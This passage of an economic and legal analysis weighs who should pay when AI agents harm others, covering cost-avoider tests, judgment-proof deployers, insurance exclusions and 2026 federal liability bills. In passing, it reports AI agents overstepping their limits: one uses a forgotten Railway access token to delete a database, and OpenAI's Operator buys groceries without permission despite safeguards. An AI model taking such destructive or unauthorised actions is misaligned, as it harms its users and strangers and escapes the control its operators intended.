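If the law had to choose one company, the totals would favour putting the loss on the deployer. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* that a court making such a choice should put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the comparison. Unlike the Hand formula, this test doesn't require the court to make the comparison itself.

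The party that could most easily take a precaution may not be the one best placed to judge whether it is worthwhile. A deployer that doesn't know what its token can do, as Crane says he didn't, can't make that judgment. Railway knew what every token could do but not where PocketOS had left this one, so the test doesn't easily settle that case.

### A deployer with $10,000

Now suppose the deployer has only $10,000 and no insurance, and is the only party strictly liable. It can't lose more than it has, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 10% of $10,000, or $1,000. Narrowing the access costs $1,000 and still leaves a 4% chance of losing everything, for a total of $1,400. The deployer therefore no longer narrows the access, and the total expected cost returns to $10,000. If the loss happens, the stranger recovers a tenth of it.

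In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) proved the general result that under strict liability, people with few enough assets take no care, and above that level care increases with wealth. The problem is smaller under negligence, because taking care removes the liability. With $12,000 in assets, the deployer would still do nothing under strict liability, since care would cost it $1,480 and carelessness $1,200. Under negligence, care would cost only $1,000, so the deployer would narrow the access if the vendor had done nothing. If the vendor added a confirmation step, the careless deployer's expected payment would fall to $600, less than the cost of care, so the deployer would leave the access broad again.

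*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) considers products whose users injure strangers. It recommends that a user who can't pay in full pay what they can and the manufacturer cover the rest. In the model, the deployer would owe $10,000 and the vendor $90,000. The vendor would add the confirmation step, since it costs $1,500 and cuts the vendor's expected liability from $9,000 to $4,500. The deployer would still take no precautions, but the total expected cost would fall to $6,500 and the stranger would recover everything. If the deployer had $40,000, it would have enough at stake to take care too.

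A contractual cap on liability can make a rich vendor behave like a poor one. If the deployer suffers the loss and the vendor owes at most $2,400, even a 10% chance of paying gives the vendor an expected cost of only $240, far less than the confirmation step would cost.

### When the companies can bargain

If the two companies can bargain, a solvent deployer that is solely liable will want the vendor to take its precaution too. Once the deployer has narrowed the access, the confirmation step would reduce the deployer's expected payments by $3,000. The vendor can add the step for $1,500 and raise its price by $2,000, leaving both companies better off. Hay and Spier similarly found that holding only users liable is enough in a competitive market, if users can pay for the harm they cause and can see how safe each product is.

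A liable vendor could likewise offer a discount to customers who narrow their agents' access. Railway could check this fairly easily because it issues the tokens. Cursor would find it harder, since the tokens on a customer's machine come from many other companies.

Customers can seldom judge safety as well as the argument requires. A developer choosing between coding assistants can compare their prices and speed in an afternoon, but can't easily tell what each would do with a forgotten access token. Strangers harmed by the agent also have no part in the bargain, so if neither company had to compensate them, the two could agree to skip both precautions.

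In *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, Hua and Spier (2019) found that bargaining can fail even when customers know exactly how safe a product is. In their model, a single seller can't tell its customers apart, so it chooses price and safety to suit the customer closest to not buying.

Suppose a light user values an agent at $1,000 a year and expects it to cause them $100 of losses. A heavy user values it at $2,000 and expects $1,000 of losses. A safeguard that halves the losses would cost the vendor $200 per customer. It is worthwhile overall because it prevents $550 of losses for $400. But the vendor charges both users the same price and can raise it by only $50 before the light user leaves, so it skips the safeguard.

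The vendor won't offer to pay for losses either, because most of the money would go to the heavy user, who was already willing to pay more than the price. Hua and Spier argue that the law should intervene here, through product liability and limits on disclaimers. If the customers with the most accidents got the least net benefit from the product, the seller would accept liability voluntarily and invest efficiently in safety.

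People who use coding agents heavily probably gain more from them and also have more accidents, so this model would predict the disclaimers in suppliers' contracts. The disclaimers support the model only weakly, since sellers have simpler reasons to avoid paying. Suppliers of coding assistants also compete for customers. In *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?*, Choi and Spier (2014) found that competing firms also set compensation too low, because generous terms appeal most to the customers most likely to need them.

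### Mistakes in court and missing logs

Negligence does best in the model partly because the courts know what care was reasonable. If a jury wrongly decided that a careful vendor didn't need a confirmation step, the vendor would drop it and the total would rise to $5,000.

Juries can also demand too much care. Suppose they require a second check that costs the vendor $900 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 loss from 1% to 0.5%. The check prevents only $500 of expected loss. But if the vendor skipped it, the vendor would be the only careless party and would pay $1,000 on average, so it spends the $900.

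*The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz, 2023) discusses why such mistakes are likely. Producers may be unable to foresee an AI system's errors, and courts may struggle to define how closely users should monitor it. Strict liability avoids the question of reasonable care, but someone still has to prove what caused the harm.

Companies also take less care if they expect that nobody can prove their fault. A vendor without a confirmation step expects to pay $4,000 if the stranger can always prove the omission. If the stranger could prove it half the time, the vendor would expect to pay $2,000, which is still more than the step costs. If the stranger could prove it a third of the time, the vendor would expect to pay about $1,333, which is less than the step costs, so it would save money by leaving the step out.

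A company that controls the logs can therefore weaken its own incentive to be careful by not keeping them. Yao's proposal to make such a company disprove the claim would remove that advantage, but it would be harsh on a small deployer that had never set up logging and had nothing to hide.

### More agents and more customers

Even perfect negligence law doesn't control how much the deployer uses the agent. Suppose the agent is worth $3,000 a year to the deployer, which spends $2,500 on both precautions because the vendor passes on its cost. The deployer gains $500, so it keeps the agent running. Strangers bear another $1,000 of expected losses that nobody has to compensate, because nobody was careless, so the agent is expected to do $500 more harm than good.

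Under strict liability, the deployer would have to count that $1,000, so it would turn the agent off. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) draws this distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. The distinction could matter a great deal for agents, since a business can go from five agents to fifty without hiring anyone. In a negligence case, a jury would ask whether the business supervised them properly, but probably not whether it needed fifty.

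Shavell added in a later paper that strict liability has little benefit when an activity is safe once people take care. Having an agent draft emails for someone to check and send is probably safe in this way, but letting one move money unattended may not be.

A vendor with many customers can write the confirmation step once for all of them, which lowers its cost per customer. If that cost fell from $1,500 to $150, the total with only the vendor taking care would fall from $6,500 to $5,150, almost as low as the total with only the deployer taking care.

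But a vendor that pays for its customers' accidents has to recover the money from all its customers. Suppose 80 of its 100 customers limit their agents' access and cause expected losses of $1,000 each, while the other 20 don't and cause $5,000 each. If the vendor can't tell which customers are careful, it adds the average, $1,800, to everyone's price. If half the careful customers then leave, the average rises to about $2,333.

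Hay and Spier warn that this can make manufacturer liability worse than liability for users alone, even when the users can't pay. That happens when safe customers are more sensitive to price than dangerous ones. A service vendor can partly avoid the problem by charging more for account-wide tokens, because it can see which customers use them.

### The case for each rule

The case for making the deployer pay is strongest where the danger depends on details that only the deployer knows. No vendor can decide for a business which passwords to keep on a machine or whether an agent needs to run overnight. The main objection is that many deployers are small, so they may have too little money for liability to deter them and may not know which precaution they are missing.

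Supporters of developer liability point out that a developer can train a model once to stop and ask before using an unfamiliar credential, which benefits every deployer. Axios reports Lior's view that leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. If deployers bear none of the loss, liability gives them no reason to narrow access, and careful deployers pay higher prices to cover losses caused by careless ones.

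Shared fault suits excessive permissions because several companies can each take only some of the useful precautions. Calo told Axios that negligence law could push AI companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. But dividing fault means a complicated lawsuit in which experts argue about the token, the prompt, the deletion command and the model, and that lawsuit may cost more than a small victim lost.

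Joint and several liability protects victims when one defendant is bankrupt, and it also gives vendors a reason to screen their customers. A cloud host that might have to pay a customer's share of the damages could require insurance before issuing an account-wide token, or refuse small customers. Under negligence, however, a host that took reasonable care isn't liable, so the rule doesn't help the victim if the deployer is bankrupt.

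Some proposals reduce liability to encourage precautions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses immunity for companies that accept audits and publish information about their systems. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state proposals would protect companies that follow practices such as those in NIST's risk management framework. Under such "safe harbours", companies know in advance what they must do, and may be more willing to disclose failures. But a company that qualifies has less reason to take precautions the safe harbour doesn't require, and victims may bear losses that the company could cheaply have prevented.

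Haykel's other alternative is a fund that pays victims without deciding who was at fault. He describes a *Washington Post* reporter who logged OpenAI's Operator agent into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. The agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had designed safeguards to prevent such purchases. A lawyer would cost more than the reporter lost, but a fund could repay him quickly. If every company paid the same levy, however, none would save money by being careful. The fund could charge companies with more accidents a higher levy, but it would then have to decide whose accidents they were. That would bring back much of the dispute over fault that the fund was meant to avoid.

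### What insurers and Railway have done

Insurance could help both when deployers have little money and when they are careless. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) argues that insurers can encourage safety by charging less to companies that meet recognised standards. Shavell's 1986 model supports this if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, insurance makes customers less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes.

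Excessive permissions should be one of the easier AI risks to observe. An insurer can ask for a list of tokens, check what each one gives access to and require an off-site backup. It would find it much harder to judge whether employees read approval prompts.

Deployers that can't cover the losses they might cause have the least reason to buy insurance. If the deployer with $10,000 insured itself for the full $100,000, nine-tenths of its premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. Weil and colleagues therefore suggest compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, along with strict liability for some harms. Another option is to require deployers to hold minimum assets, which Shavell (2005) examined as a remedy for defendants who can't pay. That would keep some careless companies from running agents, but it would also exclude some small companies whose agents do more good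 than harm.

Weil and colleagues expected AI agents to be a growing market for insurers, but some insurers have looked for ways to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect its customers' tokens or offer discounts for narrowing them. Exclusions may still make a wealthy deployer more careful, since it has to pay for its own accidents. If the deployer is too poor to pay, the stranger harmed by its agent goes uncompensated.

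The two-party model leaves out one reason for insurers to be cautious. Weil and colleagues point out that many applications may fail together if they depend on the same AI model. An insurer can plan for a steady number of separate accidents far more easily than for a faulty update that makes thousands of agents misuse tokens in the same week. The exclusions are optional, though, so an insurer can still include AI in a policy or sell AI cover separately.

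Publicity can also put pressure on vendors, in addition to the threat of damages. Railway left its deletion command unchanged after a customer's mistaken deletion on 13 April, but announced a delay for it within days of Crane's widely reported post, though no court had ruled against the company. Railway may also have feared a lawsuit, but its contracts limited what a customer could win, and publicity better explains how quickly it acted.

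Reputation seems to work best on failures that many people hear about. The deletion of a whole project in June, which Railway's new delay had not covered, attracted little attention. Outsiders such as the rental companies' customers also don't usually know which cloud host to avoid. And one company's response to one incident is weak evidence of how the rest of the industry would respond.

### Federal proposals

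In October 2026, the Trump administration favoured lawsuits over new safety rules, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also preferred existing liability law.

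Bessent's statement supports making developers pay, but existing law mostly doesn't require them to. Stanciuc also reports that legal experts have doubts about the main federal hacking law, which requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person "and yet no one could be liable". State negligence law partly fills that gap.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the hacking law. Hawley said the plan would hold AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the two senators had introduced a bill by 1 October.

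According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the US bill would make a developer liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Both could face criminal charges and civil claims.

The bill would therefore require more of developers than of deployers. A business that carelessly left a token in a file, without knowing that its agent would misuse it, would probably escape liability under the bill and face only state law claims. Deleting a database with a valid token also might not count as hacking.

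At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, praised the flexibility of state tort law but urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, Roll Call reports. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would similarly hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

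In the model, that resembles making the vendor alone strictly liable, and it carries the same risk that deployers will stop narrowing access. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a developer, after paying the victim, recover part of the money from a deployer that was careless with permissions.

An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would also direct most claims to developers. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This nearly reverses Hay and Spier's order, in which the user pays first and the manufacturer covers the shortfall. The bill would make it simpler for victims to recover damages, but a deployer supplied by a rich developer would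 have less reason to check its access tokens.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers instead. As congress.wiki (2025) summarises it, a developer would be immune from some lawsuits when trained professionals use its AI tools to serve clients. The developer would have to publish information about the system's limits and update it within 30 days of finding an important new way the system could fail. The immunity would not cover reckless or intentional wrongdoing. The disclosure rule could help deployers, because those warned that a model tends to use stray credentials would know what to fix. A professional who had read the warning would also bear more of the blame.

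Congress may also decide how much the states can do. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict and let states give stronger protection, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a different draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, it could displace California's ban on the autonomy defence and Colorado's rule for dividing fault, while leaving ordinary negligence claims in place.
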